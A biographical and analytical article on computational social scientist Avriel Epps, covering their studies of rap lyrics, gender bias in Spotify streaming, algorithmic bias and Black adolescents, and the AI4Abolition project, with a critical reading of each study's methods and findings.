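# Avriel Epps: career and research on algorithmic bias and young people

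## From rap research at UCLA to Harvard and Spotify

Avriel Epps is a computational social scientist who uses large datasets and statistical models to study social questions, mainly how biased algorithms affect young people. Epps is an assistant professor in the School of Education at the University of California, Riverside, according to the university article *Scholar recognized for advancing social change through technology* (Danelski, 2025). Around 2020 to 2022, Epps published as Avriel Epps-Darling, and some of their best-known work is under that name.

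Epps lists these degrees and posts in their CV:

| Years | Degree or post | Supervisor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | BA in communication studies, University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) | Travis Dixon (thesis) |
| 2014–2017 | Co-founder of SeekU, a college-admissions startup | none |
| 2018–2019 | Visiting research fellow, Spotify | Henriette Cramer |
| 2022 | Master's in data science, Harvard | Luke Miratrix (thesis) |
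| 2024 | PhD in education, Harvard | Nancy Hill |
| 2024–2025 | Postdoctoral fellow, Citizens and Technology Lab, Cornell | J. Nathan Matias |
| 2025– | Assistant professor of critical quantitative methods, UC Riverside | none |

Algorithmic bias means systematic differences in how an automated system treats or represents groups of people. In *Algorithmic Bias*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Birhane (2026) cites a 1996 classification by Friedman and Nissenbaum that is still useful. In their classification, a system can inherit bias from existing institutions, acquire it through technical constraints, or develop it only once people start using it. Birhane also reports that many scholars dislike the term because it makes racism or misogyny sound like an engineering accident.

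Epps has defined algorithmic bias broadly. In a 2022 public guide from the Center for Critical Race + Digital Studies, which NYU Steinhardt credits Epps with writing, algorithms count as biased if they "perpetuate the status quo and do not improve social equity" for marginalised groups. By that definition, a system that exactly mirrored its users' existing habits would be biased, even if it applied the same rule to every group.

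Most of Epps's research concerns recommendation systems, which predict what a user will want and choose which songs, videos or posts to offer. Music services base their recommendations on both a track's traits, such as tempo and genre, and the behaviour of listeners with similar habits (collaborative filtering). Because the software learns from past plays, it can repeat an imbalance in those plays when it makes new recommendations.

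### Rap on Facebook and on the Billboard chart

Epps came to this research through music. Vice reported in *Meet King Avriel, the Girl Who's Set on Changing the Game* that they enrolled at UCLA in autumn 2011, tired of record executives who took advantage of them. As King Avriel, Epps released R&B songs that drew on their course reading about gender. Wolf wrote in a July 2017 UCLA press release that the first album had been streamed nearly 2 million times.

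Epps's research question came out of arguments with music executives, who said that only drugs, sex and violence sold in "urban" music. On blogs and social media, though, Epps saw listeners taking to artists such as Drake and Frank Ocean, who did not fit the usual picture of masculinity. Epps made the disagreement the subject of an honours thesis, *Sharing Playlists and Prejudice*, under the communication scholar Travis Dixon. In an undergraduate conference abstract, *What Is Rap Really Saying?*, Epps originally predicted that cheap online production and distribution had let in new artists and so brought more pro-social themes into independent releases.

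By the time Epps and Dixon published the study in the *Journal of Broadcasting & Electronic Media* in 2017, it compared rap songs by where people find and share them instead of by who releases them. The songs came from the Billboard chart and from a panel of 600 self-described rap fans, who supplied songs they had shared on Facebook. Epps and a team of research assistants coded the lyrics of 213 songs for pro-social themes, such as gratitude, faith, community building, education and political engagement, and antisocial ones, such as aggression, crime, drug use, materialism and derogatory language about women. They used Genius, a site where fans annotate lyrics, to help interpret the songs.

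Antisocial themes appeared 47 percent more often in the Billboard songs than in the Facebook songs, and pro-social themes appeared 16.5 percent more often in the Facebook songs. Both figures are relative, so they don't show how common either kind of theme was. The Facebook songs also covered a wider range of themes.

Coding lyrics takes judgement, so Epps and Dixon measured agreement between coders using percent agreement, Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. Kappa and alpha discount the agreement expected by chance. Alpha can fall sharply when a theme is rare, because coders almost always mark it "absent" and their codes vary little. Epps and Dixon therefore kept a theme if kappa and percent agreement stayed above .70, even where alpha fell below it, and dropped themes that also did badly on the other two measures. This rule is defensible, though the evidence that coders agreed is weakest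 for the rarest themes.

Epps told Wolf that consumers were making conscious choices instead of passively accepting what the media promoted, and that labels were "leaving money on the table" by neglecting pro-social artists. The data don't fully support these claims. Six hundred devoted fans differ from the public that makes a Billboard hit, so some of the gap may reflect the audience rather than the outlet. People may also post uplifting songs on Facebook, where friends and relatives can see them, but play less uplifting ones at home. And a count of lyrical themes cannot show what a label would have earned from different artists.

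Epps began a doctorate at the Harvard Graduate School of Education in autumn 2017, advised by Nancy Hill, and in the first year led the quantitative team on Hill's research project at Medford High School. An early biography, Data for Black Lives' *Avriel Epps*, already lists algorithmic bias, digital media literacy and racial identity development as the research topics. Epps also continued to work on music, giving a talk to Spotify staff in Boston in February 2018 about the disconnect between the music industry and its consumers, and starting a $50,000 research fellowship at the company the same year. *Music, industry, and researching your own hidden curriculum* (Epps-Darling and Cramer, 2021) later described for computing students how to make this kind of move by carrying lessons from building systems "(or records)" into a new field and planning an extra curriculum for whatever they have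 not yet learned.

### Women's share of streams on Spotify

The main product of the fellowship was *Artist Gender Representation in Music Streaming*, which Epps-Darling, Bouyer and Cramer presented at the 2020 conference of the International Society for Music Information Retrieval. It follows up on the rap study, where the Billboard songs had also been less diverse than the shared ones in the artists' gender and race. At Spotify, Epps could study what people played instead of what they posted.

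Epps-Darling and colleagues divided streams into programmed ones, which come from playlists put together by editors or algorithms, and organic ones, which listeners chose by searching or opening their own library. The team took 30 days of worldwide streams from early April 2020, counted only plays of 30 seconds or longer, and looked up the main performer's gender in commercial metadata, which covered about 86 percent of streams. The metadata grouped non-binary artists with artists of unknown gender, so the team left non-binary artists out of this part of the study.

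Female artists and mixed-gender groups together had 21.75 percent of organic streams and 23.55 percent of programmed streams, a difference of about 18 plays per thousand. The difference is statistically significant (p < 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶), but with this many streams almost any difference would be.

Genre mattered far more. Male-only performers accounted for 95 percent of rap and hip-hop streams, while around 40 percent of pop streams involved a woman, alone or in a group. In metal, all-female acts had 0.7 percent of streams and mixed groups had 7.0 percent. The comparison between programmed and organic streams doesn't adjust for genre, so if Spotify's playlists lean towards pop, that alone could produce a gap of 1.8 percentage points.

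In an interview that RE•WORK, a company that runs AI events, published under the same title as the paper, Epps said that playlists made by human editors had the highest share of women, while purely algorithmic playlists and organic listening had the lowest, at roughly one stream in five or six. The "programmed" category combines editors' and algorithms' playlists. The small advantage for women in programmed streams may therefore be mostly the editors' work, and it is not good evidence that Spotify's algorithms correct for listeners' habits. The algorithms seem to have treated women about as listeners already did, which the guide Epps wrote would count as bias and a narrower definition might not.

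### Do recommendations predict what listeners choose?

For the second analysis Epps-Darling and colleagues went from streams to people. They drew a random sample of 200,000 paying US subscribers aged 13 to 90 and took their listening over 28 days ending on 30 September 2018. They wanted to know whether someone with many women in their programmed streams also has many in their organic ones. The model is an ordinary linear regression:

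Ŷ = β₁X + β₂Z + β₃(X · Z) + ε

Ŷ is the predicted share of female artists in a listener's organic streams. X holds the share of female artists in that listener's algorithmic playlists and the share in their editorial playlists, plus a constant. Z holds the controls: the listener's gender, age group and most-played genre. ε is the error. The product X · Z lets the link between programmed and organic listening be steeper for some listeners than for others, and its coefficients, the interaction terms, are where the interesting results are:

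| Interaction | Coefficient |
| --- | --- |
| Algorithmic share × male listener | +.076 |
| Editorial share × male listener | +.014 |
| Algorithmic share × age 18–24 | +.026 |
| Algorithmic share × age 25–29 | +.047 |
| Algorithmic share × age 30–44 | not significant |
| Algorithmic share × age 45–54 | −.054 |
| Algorithmic share × age 55 and over | −.060 |

If two men's algorithmic playlists differ by 10 percentage points in their share of women, the model predicts that their organic listening will differ by 0.76 points more than that of two otherwise similar women with the same gap between their playlists. This difference in slope is real but modest.

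The model explains a bit over a third of the variation between listeners (R-squared of .374, and .361 on 40,000 listeners held out of the fitting). Its typical error is about 15 percentage points, which is large given that women's overall share of streams is near 20 percent. Adding polynomial terms up to the sixth power raised R-squared only to .40, and the team kept the simpler version.

The link between streaming women in algorithmic playlists and streaming them organically was weaker among listeners over 45 than among 18-to-29-year-olds, the model's reference group. Epps-Darling and colleagues write that, compared with the younger group, listeners over 45 who streamed more women in algorithmic playlists were "less likely to listen to female artists organically", but a negative interaction term does not show that. If the slope in the reference group is b, the slope for listeners of 55 and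 over is b − .060, which is negative only if b is smaller than .060. The text does not give b, but the team describes the overall relationship as moderate and positive, so older listeners probably have a flatter positive slope.

The text also gives no coefficient for listeners under 18, the group that matters most for Epps's later work. They may well be the reference group, since a model of this kind has to leave one category out. If so, the positive coefficients for people in their twenties mean the link was stronger for them than for listeners under 18. That fits Epps's statement to RE•WORK that the association was weaker at ages 12 to 17 and strong at 18 to 24.

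The study does not establish that recommendations change what people choose to hear. "As users are listening to more female artists that are recommended," Epps said in the interview, they will stream more of them organically "down the line", and the team also refers to "future organic listening" in the abstract. But both shares come from the same 28 days, so the design cannot show that the recommendations came first. Spotify's algorithms learn from what people choose. A listener who already likes female singers will search for them and get more of them in personalised playlists, so the two shares will move together even if no recommendation ever changed anybody's taste. The programmed share also counts only songs the listener let run for 30 seconds, so it partly measures preference too.

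"This is not a causal study," Epps told RE•WORK, and the paper includes the same warning. They wanted to follow it with an experiment in which Spotify would deliberately show some users more female artists, but the fellowship had ended. They were also unsure that this would work everywhere, since a metal fan who suddenly heard women on half the tracks might just find it jarring. If the effect proved causal, Epps thought a service could optimise its algorithms for gender parity as well as listening time and likes, as long as the recommendations stayed as good.

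Epps-Darling and colleagues report no significant difference between men and women in the share of female artists they stream (p = .98), but Epps said in the interview that men stream fewer female artists on average. The two statements are inconsistent, though the second may be based on a later analysis.

### Who is there to be streamed

Women's low streaming shares could reflect a shortage of women making music. To check, the team sampled artists at six levels of popularity in February 2020, each level with ten times the streams of the one below. Professional data curators then labelled the gender of 1,330 of them by hand, this time including non-binary artists. Women, non-binary artists and mixed groups together made up a larger share at the entry level than in the middle. At the top, the share of solo women rose again, while mixed groups became rarer. The differences across levels are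 statistically significant, though not strongly (p = .025).

Epps-Darling and colleagues concluded that women face barriers both to entering the business and to advancing in it. The dip in the middle is consistent with that, but the data come from a single point in time and don't track the same artists' careers. If more women have started recording in recent years, their share would be higher at the entry level even with no barrier above it. The curators also found no information on at least 300 further artists. Epps told RE•WORK that gender data are hardest to get for artists with a handful of streams, which makes the entry-level figure the least reliable.

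In the interview, Epps said that Beyoncé will be fine whatever the algorithm does, but that musicians who make a living from music without ever becoming stars need the streams. Labels and investors put money behind artists with good streaming numbers, so a small disadvantage for them can compound.

Later figures on supply look similar. In *Our Make Music Equal Report is Unpacking Gender Equity*, the music-data company Chartmetric (2025) counted some 728,000 solo acts with self-declared pronouns and found that 18 percent use she/her, compared with 33 percent among the top 100 artists. Self-declared pronouns avoid some of the guesswork in the Spotify labels.

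The more worrying evidence about the algorithms came from the order of recommendations, which the Spotify study did not measure. Researchers at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona used the listening histories of about 330,000 people to examine how a common type of recommender orders artists. On average, users first heard a woman at the seventh or eighth song, The Independent reported in *Music recommendation algorithms increase gender gap by promoting fewer female artists*. Women's total share of the recommendations was about 25 percent, the same as their share of listening, according to Utrecht University's *Music recommenders show a strong gender bias*. A recommender can therefore match women's share of listening and still place them where fewer people will reach them. Epps-Darling and colleagues had acknowledged that they measured what people streamed, not which artists the service showed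 them. In the simulations covered in *Interview with Christine Bauer at Science Notes* (2026), the way a system ranks its recommendations affected fairness far more than assumptions about how users pick from the list.

### From listeners' age to young people

Epps pursued the role of age in the Spotify data. Their explanation in the RE•WORK interview was developmental. People between 18 and 24 are often away from home for the first time and trying out tastes and identities, so recommendations can influence them more. Younger teenagers take their cues from friends and pop culture, and most people's taste in music has settled by their thirties.

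The explanation is plausible, but Epps proposed it after seeing the result, and the published numbers fit it only loosely. The interaction term is larger for listeners aged 25 to 29 than for those aged 18 to 24, which is unexpected if the first years away from home matter most. Another possibility raised in the paper is that influences outside the platform, such as radio, affect some age groups more than others.

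Epps continued this research with a 2021 poster, presented with Bouyer and Cramer to the Society for Research on Adolescence, that compared adolescents with adults. The statistician Luke Miratrix advised Epps's 2022 Harvard master's thesis, *Artist Gender Bias in Music Streaming Recommendations*, which compared listener age groups. By then the doctoral work had moved from music to race. In the interview, Epps had wondered how their own racial identity might have developed if the internet had led them to people who called Black Lives Matter protesters rioters and looters, instead of to activists. Their dissertation, finished in 2024, deals with algorithms and Black adolescents.

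## Doctoral research on algorithms and Black adolescents

Epps made the case for this research to general readers in an October 2020 essay for The Atlantic, *Racist Algorithms Are Especially Dangerous for Teens* (Epps-Darling, 2020). The essay began with Twitter users' discovery a month earlier that photo-preview software was keeping white faces and cropping out Black ones. It then discussed a sentencing algorithm that was more likely to label Black defendants unfairly as future re-offenders, and predictive models that denied Black and Hispanic patients treatments that less sick white patients regularly received.

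Epps thought such bias would hurt teenagers more than adults, partly because teenagers use the technology so heavily. Their identities are also still forming, and Epps described the doctoral research on a Harvard lab page as a study of how biased digital products influence racial and gender identity. Epps's last reason was trust, writing in a passage quoted by the AI governance company Monitaur that people know human opinions are subjective, but algorithms "operate under the guise of computational objectivity". Epps wanted policy on data privacy and algorithmic bias to account for teenagers' psychological needs, which differ from adults'.

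Some of these steps had good evidence in 2020. About 95 percent of teenagers used smartphones by 2018, according to Tynes, McGee and English (2025), *Adolescents’ Daily Race-Related Online Experiences and Mental Health Outcomes*. Psychologists had also linked racism from other people online to poor mental health. In a 2020 diary study by English and colleagues, 101 Black adolescents reported an average of 5.2 experiences of racial discrimination a day, more of them online than offline. These experiences were associated with depressive symptoms.

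There was no comparable evidence about harm from algorithms. Even in 2025, Tynes and colleagues knew of no earlier study that connected adolescents' experiences of algorithmic bias with their mental health. Epps wrote cautiously in the essay, also titled *How the Racism Baked Into Technology Hurts Teens*, that algorithmic biases "likely" impose long-term psychological impacts. The Spotify results added little support, since the link between recommendations and listening had been weaker among minors than among people aged 18 to 24.

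The point about objectivity later gained some support. In *Teens see social media algorithms as accurate reflections of themselves, study finds* (The Conversation, 2024), researchers recommended teaching teenagers that a feed reflects "behavior and not being". Teenagers who see a feed as an accurate reflection of themselves may well accept its biases as facts too, though trusting an algorithm about race is not quite the same thing.

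### Fellowships, courses and a public guide

The Ford Foundation's fellowship programme gave Epps an honourable mention in 2019 and an $81,000 predoctoral fellowship in 2020. Epps's CV lists two more doctoral fellowships in 2023, one for $90,000 from the National Center on Race and Digital Justice and one for $35,700 from Harvard.

In winter 2021 Epps designed and co-taught a Harvard course called "Disrupting the New Jim Code", after the sociologist Ruha Benjamin's phrase for discrimination built into new technology. The course applied anti-racist principles to the study of fairness, accountability and transparency in algorithms. In spring 2022 Epps designed and co-taught another course, on algorithmic bias and ethics in educational data science. Epps also helped design an online data privacy course for Harvard Business School.

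During the same years, Epps co-wrote *A People's Guide to Finding Algorithmic Bias*, which defines bias broadly. According to NYU Steinhardt, the data journalist Meredith Broussard led the project in partnership with Rumman Chowdhury and her team at ParityAI. Epps's CV also lists the media scholar Charlton McIlwain as a co-author.

The guide assumes no technical background. It compares a machine learning algorithm to a recipe, with data as the ingredients and a predictive model as the dish, and then explains where bias can enter. The Center for Critical Race + Digital Studies lists six types:

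| Type of bias | Usual meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Historical | The data accurately describe an unequal world |
| Representation | Some groups have too few examples in the data |
| Measurement | The data record a poor stand-in for what matters |
| Aggregation | One model serves groups that differ from each other |
| Evaluation | The test data don't resemble the people the model will meet |
| Deployment | People use the model for something it was not built to do |

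Readers can then try detection and "debiasing" tools on examples from hiring, credit, risk assessment, diabetes prediction, facial recognition and the prediction of student performance. These examples include the data and code. Instagram and YouTube don't give outsiders that access, so anyone studying how their algorithms affect teenagers has to ask the teenagers or test the systems from outside, and Epps's dissertation does both.

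### Algorithms as part of a child's surroundings

Epps's dissertation is titled *Algorithms, Abolition, and African American Youth Development* in Harvard's repository, where it is dated May 2024 (Epps, 2024). Epps's CV lists a different title, which refers to "machine learning recommendation systems" and adolescent identity. The repository's title fits the contents better because one of the three articles is about selfie filters, which are not recommendation systems.

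Article 1 is in press as a chapter of *Intersectional Internet II*. Epps's CV, which runs to December 2025, lists Articles 2 and 3 as in preparation, and neither appears to have been published since. The dissertation's abstract gives no samples, measures or effect sizes for them.

Article 1 is theoretical. It adds algorithms to the bioecological model of the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who described a child as developing inside nested settings. *Extended Theoretical Framework of Parental Internet Mediation* summarises them as follows:

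| Setting | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| Microsystem | Immediate relationships, such as those with family and friends |
| Mesosystem | Connections between those settings, such as home and school |
| Exosystem | Places that affect the child indirectly, such as a parent's workplace |
| Macrosystem | Social, cultural and economic conditions |
| Chronosystem | Change in all of these over time |

Later versions of the theory include more than these circles. *Review of studies applying Bronfenbrenner's bioecological theory in international and intercultural education* calls the circles-only model outmoded and recommends the later one, in which researchers look at process, person, context and time together. "Process" here means the regular exchanges between a young person and the people and things around them, which Bronfenbrenner thought drove development.

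Other researchers had already included technology in their theories of development. Johnson and Puplampu added a "techno-subsystem" to the microsystem to cover devices and the interactions they support, according to *Positive Effects of Digital Technology Use by Adolescents*. Neo-ecological theory divides the microsystem into physical and virtual halves and holds that technology can itself take part in developmental processes, according to *Artificial Intelligence Connectedness*. Epps wants developmental scientists to study how digital environments work technically, especially the algorithms that determine what appears in them.

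This changes what a researcher has to measure. Two fifteen-year-olds might each spend three hours a day on the same app, which shows one of them speeches by protest organisers and the other clips of looting. A study that counted hours would treat their experiences as the same, while Epps's approach would need a record of what each of them saw and some idea of why the app chose it.

Researchers could record content without any theory of algorithms, but algorithms add feedback. The app picks the next video partly from how the teenager reacted to the last one, so the teenager helps shape the surroundings that then influence them. That seems right, but it also makes effects harder to establish, for the same reason that the Spotify study could not separate recommendations from existing taste. Epps extends the argument to biological processes, which the other two articles, on mental health and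 search results, don't test.

### Selfie filters and ethnic-racial identity

In Article 2, Epps studied Black adolescents in 2020, when the police killing of George Floyd set off protests around the world. Epps asked whether exploring one's ethnic-racial identity protects against the mental health effects of biased selfie filters. Ethnic-racial identity is what a person's ethnic or racial group means to them, and people explore it by actively working out that meaning.

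*Racial Bias in the Beautyverse* (2022) applied eight popular Instagram filters to a racially varied set of faces and describes the filtered faces as more alike and closer to a single standard of beauty. Tynes and colleagues add that this standard is European, citing later work. They also cite a survey by the advocacy group ParentsTogether in which 48 percent of teenagers used beauty filters at least weekly, and 61 percent of those users said the filters made them dislike how they look in real life.

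A protective effect is a claim about an interaction, like the ones in the Spotify regression. A simple version would be:

distress = a + b₁ · bias + b₂ · exploration + b₃ · (bias × exploration) + error

If biased filters do harm, b₁ is positive. If exploration protects against that harm, b₃ is negative, meaning the same exposure adds less distress for teenagers who have explored their identity more. The coefficient b₂ measures whether these teenagers are less distressed in general, which would not be enough to show that exploration protects them from biased filters.

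Epps writes in the abstract that the findings "illuminate the complex interactions" between these systems and mental health, but does not say whether the protective effect appeared. Epps's CV lists the manuscript, co-authored with the psychologist Brendesha Tynes, under a title that includes "the Protective Role of Ethnic-Racial Identity". The title suggests that Epps found the effect, but it is the working title of an unpublished paper.

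The opposite result would also make sense. A teenager who has thought hard about race may notice a skin-lightening filter that others miss, and be more upset by it. Social media can also support a positive identity. In a study cited in *A review of the impact of structural racism on lived experiences*, Black adolescents with stronger online ties to peers of their own ethnicity reported a more positive ethnic-racial identity. Distress may also lead to filter use rather than result from it, since some people may turn to filters because they already dislike how they look. In a survey of 468 filter users in India by Garg and colleagues, described in *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self*, a wish to match an ideal self predicted filter use (β = 0.538).

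### A diary study of online racism

The best published evidence on article 2's subject is a study by Tynes and colleagues that appeared in JAMA Network Open in October 2025. Epps is not an author. Participants kept a daily diary of their experiences for a set period, so they had less to remember than in a survey about the past year.

The participants were 141 Black and Black multiracial adolescents with an average age of 14.7. They came from a larger national sample of 11- to 19-year-olds recruited by the polling company Ipsos. For a week in December 2020 they answered a short daily survey about the previous 24 hours, completing six of the seven surveys on average. Tynes and colleagues wrote a new scale for algorithmic bias, from 0 (never) to 5 (constantly), with items such as using a filter "that made me look more European" and recognising that an algorithm gave biased search results.

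The model compares each adolescent with themselves from one day to the next. Simplified, it is:

yₜ = μ + φ · yₜ₋₁ + γ · xₜ₋₁ + error

Here yₜ is the adolescent's symptoms today, μ reflects their own usual level, yₜ₋₁ is yesterday's symptoms and xₜ₋₁ is yesterday's experience of, say, algorithmic bias. The coefficient γ shows whether a worse day online precedes worse symptoms, once the model allows for how the person felt already. The team estimated it separately for four kinds of experience, with 95 percent credible intervals in brackets:

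| Experience the day before | Anxiety | Depressive symptoms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Racial discrimination by individuals | 0.19 (0.01 to 0.38) | 0.30 (0.16 to 0.48) |
| Traumatic events, such as videos of police killings | 0.06 (0.01 to 0.11) | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.15) |
| Algorithmic bias | 0.16 (0.01 to 0.29) | 0.14 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Positive messages about race | 0.06 (−0.03 to 0.13) | 0.06 (−0.002 to 0.14) |

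Tynes and colleagues conclude that algorithmic bias predicts both anxiety and depressive symptoms the next day. The result for depressive symptoms is borderline because its interval starts at 0.00. The interval for positive messages starts only slightly lower, at −0.002, and the team interprets that result as no association.

Knowing the order of events is an advantage over a one-off survey, but it doesn't establish the cause. Each kind of experience had its own model, so the estimate for algorithmic bias does not adjust for the others. An adolescent who got racist comments on Tuesday may also have noticed biased search results that day, and the comments, rather than the search results, may have made Wednesday worse. The scale also combines selfie filters with searches, so it cannot isolate the effect of the filters. And adolescents can only report biased searches they notice, whereas part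 of Epps's worry in 2020 was that people don't notice them.

Adolescents who reported more algorithmic bias over the week were slightly more anxious than others (r = 0.05) but no more depressed (r = 0.01). A week is too short to test Epps's claim about long-term harm, and this one fell during the pandemic, when young people were online more than usual.

USC Rossier, Tynes's school at the University of Southern California, reported that the adolescents had 3.2 experiences of online racism a day. To get this total, the team added 2.9 daily experiences of discrimination and traumatic videos to 0.3, the average score on the algorithmic bias scale, as if that score were a count. USC Rossier also wrote that teenagers often come across racist content through biased algorithms, but the diary did not measure this.

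The study tested positive messages about race as a separate experience but did not test whether they soften the effect of a negative one, so it doesn't answer article 2's question either.

### Auditing YouTube's search results

Article 3 tests a system directly instead of using adolescents' reports. An algorithmic audit usually involves running set queries, then recording and coding the results. Sandvig and colleagues proposed such audits in 2014 as a way to detect discrimination on online platforms, according to *Searching for Representation* (2021).

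Many auditors use "sock puppets", bots that imitate users. *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions* (2024) uses them to audit COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube because they let the researcher control the conditions. Other auditors recruit real people, whose own choices affect the results. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023) describes an audit in which YouTube users with high racial resentment saw more extremist content because they typically subscribed to extremist channels.

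These YouTube audits looked for misinformation or extremism. Epps instead examined how closely the search results for Black Lives Matter matched the values of the movement's organisers. They matched on many aspects of the movement. The exception was abolition, the movement to end prisons and policing and build other ways of keeping people safe, which the videos presented more negatively.

Epps originally planned a wider study. According to Epps's CV, a 2020 talk with Zana Buçinca at a conference of Ford fellows covered YouTube's recommendation pathways and their "effects on user racial identity". *Do #BlackLivesMatter to YouTube*, a 2024 conference talk in Montpellier, covered only search results. The audit can therefore describe what a teenager might find by searching, but not what teenagers watched or how it affected them.

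It is also unclear how much the algorithm contributed to the result. YouTube's software may favour videos critical of abolition, or most videos on the subject may be critical. An auditor could distinguish between these explanations by comparing the top results with all matching videos. The results are biased in either case by the definition in the People's Guide, because they leave a marginalised group's ideas no more prominent than before. But the remedy would differ, since YouTube could stop favouring critical videos in the first case and would have to deliberately promote a minority view in the second.

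## AI4Abolition, the Cornell fellowship and a children's book

Epps also works for abolition, which YouTube's search results presented more negatively than the rest of the Black Lives Matter movement. In 2023, a year before finishing their doctorate, they co-founded AI4Abolition, a nonprofit that teaches people about AI and wants to build open-source AI tools with marginalised communities. The name refers to abolishing prisons, not AI. According to MovingWorlds' profile *AI4Abolition*, the founders had spent nearly a decade identifying how AI reinforces oppression in areas such as housing and health care, and decided that they also had to build alternatives.

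### Abolition and its alternatives to punishment

Abolitionists want to end prisons and policing, whereas reformers want shorter sentences or better prisons. American abolitionists often criticize the "prison-industrial complex", the businesses, officials and politicians with an interest in higher prison spending, whether or not it is needed. *AI for Abolition?* (Wang, Epps and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from a 1998 article by the journalist Eric Schlosser.

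Without prisons, a community needs another way to respond when someone does harm. Restorative and transformative justice are the two that AI4Abolition draws on. Suppose a teenager steals a neighbour's bicycle:

| Approach | Aim | Possible response to the theft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Punitive justice | Consequences in proportion to the harm | A fine or a period in detention |
| Restorative justice | Repair of the harm | A meeting at which the teenager and the neighbour agree how to put things right |
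| Transformative justice | Change in the conditions that led to the harm | The same meeting, plus help for the teenager, who had no other way of getting to work |

The definitions of punitive and transformative justice follow *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), which applies them to harm caused by AI systems. The two alternatives overlap in practice, and practitioners of both often hold circles, where the people harmed and the people who harmed them meet with a facilitator.

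A person can support restorative justice without being an abolitionist, since a court can refer a case to a restorative meeting and still send other people to prison. In *Restorative, Transformative Justice*, a criminology textbook chapter, Abramson and Roberts report research from Canada and elsewhere in which restorative justice reduced reoffending and left victims more satisfied. But these programmes operate in countries that also have police and prisons, so the results don't show that restorative justice could replace either.

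### JusticeGPT

AI4Abolition planned to build JusticeGPT, its "flagship tool" according to the Roddenberry Fellowship. Data for Black Lives described it as a platform to help young people of colour who have been through the criminal justice system resolve conflicts and repair harm without involving the state. Practitioners of transformative justice would help design it.

Five funders have supported AI4Abolition or its research. Epps's CV gives the amounts:

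| Funder | Year | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roddenberry Foundation | 2023 | $50,000 |
| Data for Black Lives | 2024 | $50,000 |
| New Media Ventures | 2024 | $50,000 |
| Marguerite Casey Foundation | 2024 | $10,000 |
| Echoing Green | 2025 | $100,000 |

The total is $260,000, but three of the five awards (Roddenberry, Data for Black Lives and Echoing Green) are fellowships for Epps, and it's unclear how much of that money went to the organisation. According to Salinas in *Welcoming NMV's 2024 Cohort*, New Media Ventures' announcement of its grants, AI4Abolition was still looking for another $100,000 to get through 2024. It was also looking for software developers, machine learning engineers and security specialists.

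AI4Abolition does not appear to have released JusticeGPT. By July 2025, a MovingWorlds profile instead listed REPaiR, a platform with much the same purpose of helping communities talk through harm. REPaiR is probably the same project under a new name, and it does not appear to have been released publicly either. The profile also describes a planned California Data Union, through which internet users would bargain collectively with technology companies over the data they generate.

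### The Cornell fellowship

The Rita Allen Foundation supported Epps's 2024–2025 fellowship in J. Nathan Matias's Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell with $85,000. Civic Science Fellows' *Avriel C. Epps* describes the assignment as a project to bring a wider range of people into the study of "human-algorithm behavior", or how people and algorithms influence each other.

The lab's community partners suggested topics. Some were harms, such as online harassment, racial prejudice and misinformation, and others were hopes for AI, such as wider access to knowledge and better conversations between people who disagree.

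Most publications from this collaboration were unfinished when Epps last updated the CV in December 2025. Epps and Matias were preparing a systematic review of research on human-algorithm behaviour. With ten others, they also had a paper under review at *Nature Human Behaviour* about a research centre to which people would donate their data to help study digital harms. Such data could show researchers what a platform had offered each person. Epps also contributed to a $300,000 grant that Matias won for the lab, and the two later wrote an article about OpenAI's grants for research on AI harms.

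### What practitioners wanted from AI

*AI for Abolition?*, which Epps co-wrote while at Cornell, came out of a workshop at a conference in Pisa in June 2025. Carolyn Wang of the University of Waterloo was the lead author and Epps the senior author. The other authors were Taylor Ferrari of Naropa University and Ra Ames, an independent researcher. Epps mentored all three co-authors.

Wang and colleagues wanted to build a system for practitioners of restorative and transformative justice, using a large language model (an AI system trained on text to write answers to prompts). They expected distrust because, they argue, only a few wealthy organisations can afford to develop AI, and police forces already use it in ways that harm the communities these practitioners serve. They also criticise academics who study marginalised people mainly to benefit themselves. They therefore chose participatory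 design, in which a system's intended users help design it.

The team interviewed nine practitioners from around the United States, aged 27 to 64, with nearly 100 years of experience between them. Six of them then joined the four researchers for what the team called a "dreaming session". The researchers presented their findings from the interviews so that the practitioners could correct them, and gave a short introduction to AI. The practitioners then split into three groups. Each group imagined being called in to mediate a conflict and worked out what technology might help. Finally, the groups came back together and decided which features mattered most.

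From the interviews and the session the team drew six principles, then turned them into 12 questions about a model's output:

| Principle, in short | Questions | What they ask about the output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violence creates more violence | 2 | Does it suggest non-violent actions? Does it avoid words such as "punishment" and "should"? |
| Harm depends on context and on people's social position | 2 | Does it consider power and privilege? Does it avoid stereotypes? |
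| What people do to each other, they do to themselves | 1 | Does it acknowledge that everyone involved is connected? |
| People need each other to be accountable | 1 | Does it assume that everyone can take responsibility for their actions? |
| People can't spread what they don't practise | 4 | Does it prompt practitioners to check their own stress, biases and limits, and to lean on their community? |
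| Laws and rules are sometimes obstacles | 2 | Does it recognise when official channels make harm worse? Does it explain the shortcomings of existing institutions? |

Four of the 12 questions are about the practitioner's own state of mind and support, so a simple average would give the fifth principle four times the weight of the third or fourth. None of the questions covers whether the advice is legally accurate or whether someone is in immediate danger. An annotator might consider these things when choosing between two replies, but the 12 ratings wouldn't record them.

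The practitioners listed these tasks for an AI assistant:

- writing educational material for participants or the public
- gathering background information before a process starts
- preparing agendas and other paperwork
- recording sessions and their outcomes
- analysing sessions, for instance their tone, to give the practitioner feedback
- talking with practitioners afterwards so that they can reflect and unload
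- producing statistics on the effects of their work

The statistics were partly for funders. One practitioner expected to be asked questions such as "how many people did you help?" and to have no figures to give.

These tasks are more modest than what AI4Abolition had planned for JusticeGPT, which was meant to help young people resolve their conflicts. Wang and colleagues note that the AI would not interact with the participants in these tasks. One practitioner imagined an AI that listened to a meeting and suggested questions, but most of the listed tasks are office work and support for the facilitator.

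Recording is the riskiest item because a transcript of a circle may include someone admitting to a crime, and police or a court could try to obtain it. The team mentions rules for protecting data as later work, but practitioners who want to keep the state out would presumably need those rules before recording anything.

### The planned test

To find out which models could do this work, Wang and colleagues planned to write prompts based on materials from the practitioners' jobs. Because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, they would run each prompt 10 times on each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a system called Change Agent.

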